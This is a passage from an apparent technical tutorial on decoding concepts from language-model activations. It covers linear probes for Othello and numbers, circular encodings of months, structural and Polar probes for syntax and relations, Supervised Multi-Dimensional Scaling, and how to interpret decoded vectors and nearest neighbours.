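
Even the successful labels leave out some of what the model represents. For example, a linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score of 97% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). Like the 64 yes-no probes for the chess king, the Othello probes don't show which squares are neighbours. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes of this kind don't reveal how information is arranged globally. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weight vectors and saw something like the board's grid, but an untrained network also gave a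 jumbled version of it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that independent probes ignore the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts.

### Linear or logarithmic units

When a readout is fit to numbers by least squares, the scale of the target determines how much each error counts. Suppose the correct answers are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a readout returns exactly double each time. The errors are then 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the largest accounts for 99% of the total squared error. The fit will therefore mainly reduce errors on large numbers, even if small ones are fit poorly. If the target is the base-2 logarithm instead, each of the four errors is exactly 1, so they count equally. On a linear scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1,000 and 1,010, while on a logarithmic scale they are as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000.

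The reason for taking logarithms is sometimes purely statistical. In a separate experiment with small models that combine the results of several studies, Garg took the logarithm of one target because this reduced its skew from 3.9 to −0.6. There is also evidence that the logarithm suits the way language models represent numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models compress large numbers in a way that resembles the human sense of quantity. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fitted linear probes to the base-2 logarithm of numerals in Mistral 7B. R² was above 0.998 on controlled prompts that mixed decimal and scientific notation, but only 0.51 on text from scientific papers, perhaps because numbers there play many roles and the model keeps them in different subspaces.

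Other researchers had found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which compares distances between activations, argues that the linear and logarithmic findings are compatible because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. A simple calculation supports this. If an activation contains only the logarithm of a number n, a linear readout for n has an R² of 0.99 for whole numbers from 100 to 200, but 0.76 for whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. A high R² over a narrow range is therefore weak evidence about whether the activation encodes n or its logarithm, and distinguishing them requires examples that span several powers of ten.

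The right unit can also depend on what the model does with the quantity. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron containing the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Newton's law uses the square, so squared distance may well be the more natural quantity for that model.

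### Quantities that wrap around

If we number the months 1 to 12, December and January are 11 units apart, while June and July are one unit apart. A readout that can't distinguish December from January may return their average, 6.5, which lies between June and July.

The usual remedy is to put the months on a circle and decode two numbers, as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays:

(cos(2πn/12), sin(2πn/12))

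December (n = 12) is then at (1, 0), January at (0.87, 0.50) and June at (−1, 0). December is 0.52 from January and 2 from June, and all neighbouring months are equally far apart. The average of December and January is (0.93, 0.25), which is at an angle of 15°, halfway between them. To turn a decoded vector back into a month, we take its angle and divide by 30°.

Longitude has the same flaw, since 179° east and 179° west are almost the same place but their values, 179 and −179, differ by 358. Decoding longitude as a point on a circle would fix this, but neighbouring places near the poles could still be far apart on the circle. Decoding each place as a point on a globe, with three coordinates, avoids both problems.

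Sine and cosine also assume that the months are evenly spaced, though a model might store the summer months closer together. They leave out anything that isn't on the circle, such as the year. And as with the chessboard, the fit can map 12 unrelated directions onto a perfect ring, so a good score doesn't show that the model stores the months in a circle.

### Outputs that must sum to one

The three states of an Othello square are exclusive, so their probabilities sum to one and any two determine the third. As with the softmax probes described earlier, only the differences between the scores matter, so scores of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Each square therefore needs two directions in activation space. The whole board has 64 × 3 = 192 outputs but needs at most 128 directions.

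*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model has a second linear copy of the board state. Probes that classified each square as mine, yours or empty were 99.4% accurate. The paper then removed each probe's two directions from the activations. New probes trained on what was left were 33% accurate, no better than picking one of the three states at random, so no other linear copy was available.

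Ridge regression has the same redundancy. If the targets are ones and zeros that sum to one in every example, the decoded outputs also sum to exactly one, though some may be negative. Dropping one output therefore loses no information, but it distorts the geometry. With all three outputs, the points for mine (1, 0, 0), yours (0, 1, 0) and empty (0, 0, 1) are all 1.41 apart. With only the first two, mine and yours are still 1.41 apart, but each is only 1 from empty. Plotting the three states as the corners of an equilateral triangle keeps the distances equal in two dimensions.

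### How many dimensions?

A readout of latitude and longitude clearly needs two outputs. In other cases the researcher has to choose the number of dimensions, such as how many principal components to feed into a readout, or how many shared directions to allow a readout with 20 outputs. Adding dimensions never makes a least-squares fit worse on the training set, so the training score can't be used to choose the number.

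The standard solution is to hold back a validation set as well as the test set. We fit readouts of several sizes on the training set, compare them on the validation set, and score only the winner on the test set. Suppose the validation scores are as follows:

| Components used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The decline at 50 components is overfitting. Three components score slightly higher than two, but if using different splits moves the scores by 0.03, that difference could be noise, and it is reasonable to choose two because it is simpler. The separate test set is necessary because the best score in any comparison is usually partly due to luck.

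Garg used this procedure to choose a layer for the Othello probes, with 60% of the games for fitting, 20% for selection and 20% for the final score. He split the data by game rather than by position because two positions from one game can be nearly identical, so a readout fitted on one can score misleadingly well on the other. Similarly, prompts that differ only in a name should stay in the same split if the readout is meant to work on new kinds of sentence.

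The most relevant components may not come first. The weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral usually appeared on the second and third components, so keeping only the first two would have lost one of the circle's two dimensions. The low-rank constraint described earlier avoids this problem because it uses the labels to choose which directions to keep. Either method gives the number of dimensions that the readout needs for these examples. A model may use more dimensions for distinctions that the examples don't contain.

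### Building a space from symbols

A fixed set of axes is awkward for decoding combinations of concepts, such as "the currency of Mexico is the peso". Giving every possible pair its own axis would take about 4.5 million axes for 3,000 concepts. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a vector symbolic architecture, which represents symbols as vectors and combines them with arithmetic.

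Each of 2,996 concepts gets a random vector of 4,096 entries, all either 1 or −1. Random vectors of this length are almost at right angles to one another, so they are hard to confuse. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry "binds" them into a pair. With only four entries, let Mexico be (1, −1, 1, −1) and peso be (1, 1, −1, −1). Their pair is

Mexico × peso = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Multiplying the pair by Mexico again gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is peso, because every entry of Mexico times itself is 1. Adding vectors "bundles" several pairs into one vector. If we bundle Denmark × krone with Mexico × peso and multiply by Mexico, the result is peso plus a vector that resembles nothing on the list. When the vectors have thousands of entries, peso is still easily the best match.

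To map activations into this space, Bronzini and colleagues trained a network on analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", removing the last word from the language model's input. The network takes a summary of the second half of the language model's layers at the last token. It has three layers and 55–71 million parameters, so it is not a linear readout, but its output is a vector that one can query in a similar way. They tested it on analogies reworded as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to".

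Across six models, the method ranked the missing word first in 83% of cases. Scrambling the activations reduced this to 8%, and querying with unrelated concepts reduced it to 10%. The vocabulary readout found the word in 54% of cases. The probe's results could differ greatly from a model's own answers. For example, Llama 4 Scout gave the right next token only 8% of the time, mostly because it produced a blank space first, but the probe retrieved the right word from its activations 87% of the time.

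These figures probably overstate how much the models encode. The test analogies used the same pairs of concepts as the training analogies, in different wording. The probe has over 50 million parameters, so it could learn that Mexico goes with peso and then need only "Mexico" and "currency" from the activation. The scrambling test shows that the output depends on the activation, but not whether the model or the probe supplied the answer. Training the same probe on the activations of an untrained model would help distinguish these cases. The retrieval procedure also tries several query concepts and picks the best one partly by comparing the results with the correct answer, which can only raise the score.

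The method also can't find a concept that isn't on its list. It found no concepts in 89.5% of arithmetic analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", averaged over two models. The models may not represent the answer at that point, or the probe may be unable to read it. On ordinary questions and answers, with no fixed template, the similarity between decoded and correct vectors fell from 0.89 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 (scrambled activations gave 0.24). Because the main version maps only from activations to symbols, it can't test whether changing a symbol changes the output. A preliminary version that maps in both directions changed the language in which a model continued a text.

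### Fixing the space in advance or taking it from the activations

The main advantage of fixing the target space before the experiment is that decoding into it can fail. When linear probes failed to decode Othello-GPT's board as black/white/empty, no one could reinterpret the axes to turn the result into a success. But it was not clear from the failure which space to try next. For several months, the best available conclusion was that Othello-GPT had no linear representation of the board, although it had one in coordinates nobody had tested.

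Principal components and sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they start from the activations. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of Othello-GPT, describes the aim of an autoencoder as a one-to-one match between its features and interpretable concepts. But it is hard to find out what each feature stands for. Bronzini and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same activations as their own probe and named each latent after the vocabulary tokens it promoted. For "king is to queen as son is to", the strongest latents in one model had sensible names, such as "man", "girl", "boy" and "gender", but none was named "daughter", the correct answer. Across all the analogies, the ten strongest latents included the right word in 46% of cases. The hundred strongest included it in 82%, but it is easy to find a name that fits among a hundred. Because the names came from the vocabulary, the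 method still had the vocabulary's limits.

The two approaches work best in sequence. A researcher can find a candidate space in the activations, write down what each axis should mean, and then test the space on new examples as if it had been fixed from the start. In Othello, a researcher might notice a direction that separates the discs differently on odd and even moves, guess that it stands for "mine" and "yours", and score those labels on games not used to form the guess.

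## What can be decoded when only distances or relations are known?

The readouts described so far need a correct position for each known example, and for many concepts nobody can supply one. For example, a linguist can count the grammatical links between "chef" and any other word in a sentence, but can't give "chef" a position in the sentence's grammar. Researchers can instead fit a readout to distances like these, or to relations such as "left of" and "mother of", and get the positions from the fitted readout.

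### The structural probe

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) did this for grammar. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about the paper, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it comes directly before "was".

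The structural probe is a matrix B, fitted so that squared distances match the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The same B is used for every sentence. Gradient descent adjusts it to reduce the average absolute error over all pairs of words in the training sentences, whose trees come from human annotators.

Squared distances worked better than plain ones. Hewitt and Manning left the reason open, but a small tree suggests one. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from the others. With plain distances, any two dependents must be on opposite sides of the verb, which leaves no place for the third. With squared distances, the verb can be at the origin and the dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), since the squared distance between any two dependents is 1 + 1 = 2. Squared distances can fit any tree exactly if each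 link has its own perpendicular direction. A sentence of 20 words has 19 links, so an exact fit takes 19 dimensions.

To turn the decoded distances back into a tree, Hewitt and Manning took the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. They tested two language models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, on annotated newspaper text:

| Source of the tree | Correct links | Rank correlation of distances |
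|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| Word vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is 1 when the decoded distances are in the same order as the true ones and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It tests more of the geometry than the share of correct links does. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) point out in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* that a probe could get every link right by putting linked words close together and all other words far apart. The correlation also depends on whether "store" is further from "was" than "went" is.

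The untrained layer's 59.8% is a better baseline than zero, because word order and word identity already reveal a lot of grammar. Hewitt and Manning expected a more complex probe to find more correct links, but they were testing the narrower claim that one linear map makes the whole tree visible as distances. Giving B more than 64 or 128 rows did not improve the results further, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024 numbers. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this protocol, fitting a 64-row B at each layer.

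### Why the axes have no meaning

Suppose the readout has only two outputs and puts "chef" at (0, 0), "the" at (1, 0) and "was" at (0, 1). The squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, as the tree requires. The first axis seems to pick out "the". But if we rotate the points by 45°, "the" moves to (0.71, 0.71) and "was" to (−0.71, 0.71). The distances stay the same, so the fit is just as good, but the second axis now separates "chef" from the other two words, which have the same value on it.

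If Q is any rotation or reflection, QB fits exactly as well as B. Adding the same vector to every position also leaves the fit unchanged. Distances therefore determine the positions only up to shift, rotation and reflection, so a single output of the probe has no meaning by itself. In the latitude readout, by contrast, the labels determined which output was latitude.

The fit determines the matrix A = BᵀB, which is the same for every rotated version QB because (QB)ᵀ(QB) = BᵀB. It also determines the subspace, the distances between words, and the angles between the arrows that join them. Two fitted probes can be compared on these quantities, or compared directly after rotating one to match the other. Plotting the positions on their principal components gives definite axes, but these come from PCA's rule for choosing axes rather than from the fit.

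Hewitt and Manning fitted another matrix, B, so that the squared length of Bh matches a word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. Because lengths are measured from the origin, the positions can still be rotated but no longer shifted without changing the decoded depths. The word with the smallest decoded depth was the true top of the tree in 90% of sentences for BERT-large, compared with 64% for the untrained layer. Depth also gives each link a direction, because the deeper word depends on the shallower one.

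### From distance to type of relation

A distance of one link shows that two words are related but not how. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same pattern of links and differ only in the types of link, because the subject and object are swapped.

Chi and colleagues found signs that the direction of the arrow between two linked words reflects the type of grammatical link. They fitted structural probes to a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, then computed the arrow B(h_head − h_dependent) for each link. The probe had learned only which words were linked, but in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot the arrows formed clusters that mostly matched linguists' categories, such as subject and object. English and French links of the same type fell in the same clusters. Some clusters divided the categories differently, with adjectives before the noun separate from adjectives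 after it. It would be risky to conclude much from this plot alone, because t-SNE is non-linear and can exaggerate clusters, and a PCA plot of the same arrows showed no clear pattern.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a "Polar Probe" on direction as well as distance. Its added objective makes arrows of the same type parallel and arrows of different types perpendicular. They then tested how well the angle between two arrows showed whether their types matched. The Polar Probe scored 95%, the raw activations 80% and the structural probe 74%, where chance is 50%. The structural probe scored lower than the raw activations, so fitting distances alone had discarded some information about type. A Polar Probe fitted to an untrained model scored 50%.

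### The Polar Probe beyond grammar

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, applied the method to facts that a model reads in its prompt, such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." Each prompt describes a graph, a set of entities joined by typed relations. There are five domains:

| Domain | Entities | Relations |
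|---|---|---|
| Order of variables | x, y, z | greater than, less than |
| Spatial layout | ball, shirt, plane | left of, right of, above, below |
| Social interaction | farmer, pilot, teacher | follows, helps |
| Family tree | James, Amelia, Joseph | mother, father, son, daughter, sibling |
| Metro map | lake, mall, hospital | next or previous stop on a line |

For each domain, the training set has 30 graphs with 20 descriptions each, and the test set has 50 new graphs with 30 descriptions each. The descriptions list the relations in random order and randomly swap equivalent wordings, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James". Related entities still tend to be mentioned close together, so a probe could succeed by measuring the distance between them in the text. To prevent this, each prompt ends by listing the entities in a fixed order, as in "Who are James, Joseph,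 and Amelia?", and the probe reads the activations at those names.

Write δᵢⱼ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ) for the decoded arrow between entities i and j. The structural loss depends on the arrows' lengths:

structural loss = 1 − ρ(decoded distances, path lengths in the graph)

Here ρ is the rank correlation over all pairs in a graph, averaged over graphs. Ranks change in jumps, so training uses a smooth approximation of them. This loss depends only on the order of the decoded distances, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged. The scale is therefore arbitrary, as well as the rotation.

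For the angular loss, each relation type r gets a learned arrow p_r, its prototype:

angular loss = average of (cos(δᵢⱼ, p_r) − m)²

The average covers every related pair and every relation type. The target m is 1 if i stands in relation r to j, −1 if j stands in relation r to i, and 0 if neither holds. Suppose the prototypes for "left of" and "below" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the arrow for "the ball is below the shirt" is (3, 4). Its cosines with the prototypes are 0.6 and 0.8, while the targets are 0 and 1, so the average squared error is (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 0.2. An arrow of (0, 5) would have no error. Training minimises the structural loss plus 5 times the angular loss.

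Rotating B and the prototypes together changes neither loss, so the axes are still arbitrary. But the prototypes are meaningful, because an arrow that lies along the "left of" prototype still lies along it after any such rotation.

### How well the Polar Probe works

In Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation peaked at about 0.80 for distances and about 0.50–0.70 for relation types, both at around layers 12–15. In an untrained copy of the model, both correlations were close to 0 at every layer. On a grid, even a perfect layout can't quite score 1 for distances, because points two links apart can be separated by a straight-line distance of 2 (two steps right) or 1.41 (one step right and one up).

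Family trees had fairly high type scores even in the early layers, probably because first names reveal gender. Metro maps had the lowest type scores. About 32 dimensions were enough for most of the performance in every domain, and the type score for the order of variables peaked with only two dimensions.

Probe scores fell as graphs grew. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the type score by more than half. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this to the rapidly growing number of possible graphs. The model could also be representing the relations less accurately in larger graphs, and the probe scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

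The main experiments used only 13 entity names per domain, so a probe could partly memorise how each name behaves. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore tested the probes on 13 new names per domain, and separately on new wordings such as "rightward of". Scores fell modestly with the new wordings and much more with the new names, though even then they stayed well above chance. This means the original performance depended partly on the particular names.

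They also tested whether changing the decoded relation changes the model's answers. The model read a graph and answered a question such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" They used the pseudoinverse of B to convert a prototype into a direction in activation space. This gives the smallest change to the activation that moves the decoded position by the prototype. They added or subtracted this direction at the token of the correct answer. In the middle layers, adding it raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting it lowered it.

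This is evidence that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model uses the whole layout, because the test compared only the two signs of the prototype and tracked only the correct answer. A stricter test would move the ball to the other side of the plane and check whether every related answer changes to match. The evidence is weaker for distances than for directions. Across 500 graphs, the correct answer tended to score lower when errors in the decoded relation type were larger, but not when errors in the decoded distance were larger.

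### Relations that arrows can't represent

A polar layout treats following a relation as adding an arrow, and the order of addition doesn't matter. This suits "left of" and "below", since going left and then down ends at the same place as going down and then left. But order does matter for family relations. A perfect polar layout would put your mother's father and your father's mother at the same point, because both are reached by adding the "mother" and "father" arrows.

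Symmetric relations have a similar problem. If Emily and Amelia are sisters, the same "sibling" arrow must point from Emily to Amelia and from Amelia to Emily, which is possible only if its length is zero. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore gave siblings no prototype and used them only in the structural loss. On a metro map, two stations can be close together on the page but many stops apart by train.

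Diego-Simón and colleagues expect the code to hold in these domains only among entities a few links apart, if at all. A poor score on a family tree could therefore mean either that the model lacks the information or that it stores the information in a form that arrows can't capture.

### Comparing shapes with Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling

The Polar Probe tests one kind of layout, while *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares several. The user writes a distance function for each candidate shape, and the paper's method, SMDS, measures how well each shape fits the same activations.

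For calendar dates, each label y is a number from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December). If dates lie on a line, the distance between two of them is δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|. If they lie on a circle of radius 1, it is the length of the chord, the straight line joining the two points:

d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ))

Take 29 December and 3 January, the 363rd and 3rd days of the year. Their labels are 362/364 = 0.995 and 2/364 = 0.005, so δ = 0.989. On the line, they are almost as far apart as two dates can be. On the circle, the shorter way round is 1 − δ = 0.011, which gives d = 2 sin(0.0345) = 0.07, while 3 January and 3 July are 2.00 apart. (This scale puts 31 December and 1 January at the same point, so the gap across New Year counts as four days instead of five.)

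Classical multidimensional scaling then converts the table of distances into coordinates. It squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, adds back the overall average and multiplies by −½, which produces a table of inner products. The eigenvectors of this table with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates. For chord distances between months, the coordinates form the same ring as the sine and cosine targets, possibly rotated or reflected.

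The last step is ordinary ridge regression from activations to these coordinates, using the formula from the first section with λ = 0.1. The readout is still y = Wh + c, even though the user specified distances instead of coordinates. Tiblias and colleagues use three outputs for every shape to make the comparison fair.

To score a shape, they decode examples that the fit didn't use and compute the stress:

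S = sum of (decoded distance − intended distance)² / sum of (intended distance)²

Both sums run over all pairs of held-out examples. A perfect fit has a stress of 0, and decoding every example to the same point gives a stress of 1. The reported score is −log S, so higher is better, and a score of 2.3 means a stress of about 0.1.

### Circles, lines and clusters

The prompts describe three people and end with an incomplete sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". The table shows the average scores for Llama 3.2 3B over 500 resamplings of the data:

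| Shape | Distance function | Dates | Durations | Seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 1.85 | 1.87 | 6.31 |
| Logarithmic line | difference of log y | 1.23 | **2.94** | 6.23 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 2.15 | 2.10 | 6.55 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)) | **2.27** | 1.87 | 6.52 |
| Clusters | 0 if same, 1 if different | 0.46 | 1.16 | **6.85** |

The best shape was a circle for dates, a logarithmic line for durations and separate clusters for seasons. These results were the same in nearly all the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models tested, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The circle for dates is consistent with the rings that Engels and colleagues found for weekdays and months.

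Tiblias and colleagues warn that the logarithmic line, despite its score, could be an artefact of the durations chosen for the prompts. These ranged from one day to four years and were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically.

The date and season tasks used the same kind of context, with days such as "the 16th of January", and differed only in the final question. The date question asked who did something first, and the season question asked who did it in a given season. At the end of the prompt, the dates formed a circle for the date question and four clusters for the season question. A concept may therefore have different shapes within one model.

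For cities, the method extends the flat map that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded. Tiblias and colleagues compared a plane, a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface. The sphere, which uses straight-line distances through the Earth, scored highest in all three models tested (2.14–2.29), followed by surface distances (1.98–2.12).

### Near-ties and controls

The scores for different shapes are often close. Tiblias and colleagues first repeated a ten-way split of the data five times, and for most tasks the best shape was not significantly better than the next one to three shapes. They then drew 500 resampled datasets, which separated the best shape from the rest in every task but one. That task, a question about cold and warm months, has only two labels. Any shape can fit two clusters, so nearly all the shapes had identical scores.

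Seasons have a milder form of the chessboard's problem, because the fit can place four unrelated clusters on a line or a circle. This explains why the line (score 6.31, stress about 0.2%) and the clusters (score 6.85, stress about 0.1%) both fit nearly perfectly. Their ranking is therefore little evidence of how the model arranges the seasons. Dates are a better test because they have 365 values, far too many for three outputs to arrange arbitrarily.

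Resampling also can't make a small difference important. With enough resamples, any consistent gap becomes statistically significant, even the small one between the circle (2.27) and the semicircle (2.15) for dates. The test shows that the circle's higher score doesn't depend on a particular split of the data, but the semicircle may still be a good description.

As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and refitted the best shape. In Llama 3.2 3B, this cut the score from 1.93 to 1.00 for dates, from 3.00 to 0.51 for durations and from 5.51 to 1.00 for seasons. The fitting procedure therefore doesn't create these shapes by itself. The shuffled scores also provide a baseline for data with no structure to find. This baseline is often well above zero because even randomly placed points are sometimes about the right distance apart.

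To test whether the model uses the subspace, they added random noise to the activation at the date, at the first layer and only along the directions that SMDS had found. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell as the noise grew, even when the subspace had just two dimensions. The same noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect below 100 dimensions. So these few directions carry information that the model uses. The test doesn't show whether the circular arrangement matters, because the noise would scramble the date however the dates were arranged. Noise at later layers had a weaker effect, perhaps because the date had already been copied to other tokens.

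A clear shape doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The Qwen and Gemma models had well-formed shapes but answered no better than chance. Among the three Llama models that did better than chance, SMDS scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with accuracy.

The main limit of SMDS is that it ranks only the shapes it is given. If the dates lay on an oval, or on a ring that also rose and fell in a third dimension, the circle could still rank first because nobody had tested the better shape. A shape can also rank first when all the candidates fit poorly. For times of day, a circle ranked first in Llama at the end of the prompt, but it scored only 1.21, compared with 0.99 for shuffled labels, and Tiblias and colleagues concluded that there was no well-organised shape at that position.

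## How should a single decoded vector be read?

A fitted readout returns a point for every activation, including those from ambiguous text or text unlike anything in the training set. Some of these points match no known example, and some correspond to no possible value of the concept. The loss that the readout was fitted to minimise is a useful starting point for interpreting them.

### The average of the possible answers

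Most readouts minimise squared error. Suppose many inputs produce the same activation, and the correct answer is y₁ for a share p₁ of them, y₂ for a share p₂, and so on. If the readout returns the point v for that activation, its average squared error is

p₁‖y₁ − v‖² + p₂‖y₂ − v‖² + … = ‖ȳ − v‖² + V

Here ȳ = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … is the average correct answer, and V is the average squared distance of the answers from ȳ. V doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest when v = ȳ. A linear readout uses the same W and c for every activation, so we can't set v separately for each one. Least squares finds the W and c that bring Wh + c as close as possible to ȳ over the training examples. A decoded vector therefore approximates the average correct answer given the activation.

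That average can be a place that is none of the possible answers. Suppose a text mentions "Paris", and 80% of texts with that activation mean the city in France (48.86° north, 2.35° east) while 20% mean the one in Texas (33.66° north, 95.56° west). Then

latitude = 0.8 × 48.86 + 0.2 × 33.66 = 45.8° north

longitude = 0.8 × 2.35 + 0.2 × (−95.56) = −17.2, or 17.2° west

This point is in the Atlantic, about 700 km from Spain. It is a mathematical prediction, not a measurement from any model. If a model interprets "Paris" as the French city as soon as it reads the word, a good readout will return a point near that city.

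The same point can also arise without any ambiguous training examples. If the activation is 80% of the French city's activation plus 20% of the Texan city's, any linear readout that decodes both cities correctly will return the same mixture of their coordinates. A text about a ship at that position could give the same decoded vector. A reader can't tell these cases apart from two coordinates, but could with a readout that returned a probability for each candidate place.

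### Angle and radius on a circle

Averaging different points on a circle also gives a point inside it. On a unit circle, the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday lies in Tuesday's direction. Each day is 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° from Tuesday, so the midpoint's radius is cos(51.4°) ≈ 0.62. Someone who converts the decoded vector to an angle and reports "Tuesday" discards the short radius, which is evidence that the answer might be something else.

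The radius measures how concentrated the possible answers are around the circle:

| Possible days | Direction of the average | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Tuesday | 1.00 |
| Monday 80%, Wednesday 20% | Between Monday and Tuesday, nearer Monday | 0.78 |
| Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday equally | Tuesday | 0.75 |
| Monday or Wednesday equally | Tuesday | 0.62 |
| Thursday or Sunday equally | Between Friday and Saturday | 0.22 |
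| All seven equally | None | 0 |

A small radius also makes the angle unreliable. An error of 0.1 perpendicular to the decoded vector rotates it by 6° when the radius is 1, but by 24° when the radius is 0.22, which is almost enough to change the nearest day.

Even the angle and radius together don't identify the mixture. If Tuesday has a probability of 68% and the other six days about 5% each, the average is again in Tuesday's direction with a radius of 0.62. So the same decoded vector is compatible with Tuesday being likely and with Tuesday being impossible. We would need experiments to find out whether real models put ambiguous days at these points.

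### Shrinkage towards the average

Decoded vectors are usually less spread out than the correct answers because the readout is imperfect, so a radius below 1 doesn't always mean that the text is ambiguous. For least squares on the training set, the variance of each output is R² times the variance of the correct answers. If R² is 0.64 for latitude, places 10° north of the mean latitude decode, on average, to 6.4° north of it.

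Stretching all the outputs to correct this would be a mistake. Among places that decode to 6.4° north of the average, the typical true position is also about 6.4° north. Some are further north, and others are nearer the average but have decoded positions that errors pushed north. Stretching would improve the estimates for the first group and worsen them for the second.

Ridge regression shrinks the outputs further, mainly where they depend on directions in which the activations barely vary. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) proves that, on the training set, the largest spread of the decoded vectors in any direction is never greater than the largest spread of the correct answers. This holds even without the ridge penalty (λ = 0), so the penalty is not the only source of shrinkage.

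Unequal shrinkage also distorts angles. If a readout of a circle shrinks its first output to 0.9 of the true value and its second to 0.6, a point at 45° decodes to 34°. If the circle represents months, which are 30° apart, this 11° error is over a third of a month. Checking the radius and angle of unambiguous held-out examples shows how much of the distortion comes from the readout.

### Impossible outputs

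A linear function's output has no upper or lower limit, so it can return impossible values, such as a latitude of 95°, a chess king on the ninth file, or probabilities of (0.7, 0.5, −0.2).

An impossible output, such as a chessboard file of 9 or a negative probability, can't be an average of possible answers, so it shows that the linear approximation has failed for that activation. One common reason is that the true average levels off while the readout continues in a straight line. For example, the probability of an event may rise steeply in the middle of a range and flatten near 0 and 1, so a straight line fitted to it overshoots at both ends. The activation may also lie far outside the range of the training examples.

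The usual repair is to move an invalid output to the nearest valid point, which for (0.7, 0.5, −0.2) is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Replacing the negative entry with zero and dividing by the new total gives (0.58, 0.42, 0) instead. Moving to the nearest valid point never increases the distance to the correct answer if the set of valid points is convex. But it also hides the failure, so the raw output should be kept. The approximation can still fail when the raw output is valid.

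### Naming a vector by its nearest known example

People often want a word rather than coordinates, so they look for the known example nearest to the decoded vector. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) used this method to identify words from brain scans, including words missing from the training data. Nine people viewed 60 nouns in a scanner. Each noun's position in a 218-dimensional target space came from people's answers to questions such as "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?". A ridge readout mapped each scan to this space, and the noun nearest to the resulting vector was the answer.

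The method chose correctly between two held-out nouns 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When ranking 941 nouns, it put the right one first in 26 of 540 trials, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Its mistakes were often informative, so the list of nearest nouns may be useful even when the top one is wrong. For a scan of someone thinking about celery, the four nearest nouns were "beet", "artichoke", "grape" and "cabbage", with "celery" fifth.

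When the candidates were only the original 60 nouns, the method picked the held-out noun in 12 of 540 trials, compared with 9 expected by chance. The other 59 candidates were all training nouns, and Palatucci and colleagues noted that the readout was biased towards them. A test is therefore unusually hard when every wrong option comes from the training set.

A longer list of candidates also leaves less room for error. Palatucci and colleagues use the formula

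chance of a false neighbour within distance z = 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ

where R is the chance that a randomly drawn candidate lies within z of the decoded vector, and n is the number of candidates. If R is 0.1%, the chance of at least one false neighbour is 6% with 60 candidates and 61% with 941. The same error can thus be harmless with one list and fatal with another.

Every decoded vector has a nearest neighbour, even when nothing on the list fits. For the Atlantic point decoded from "Paris", it would probably be a city in north-western Spain. Reporting the distance along with the name would show that the match is poor.

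### Hubs

In spaces with many dimensions, a few points can be among the nearest neighbours of a large share of the others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, called this "hubness" and studied it by counting how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of other points.

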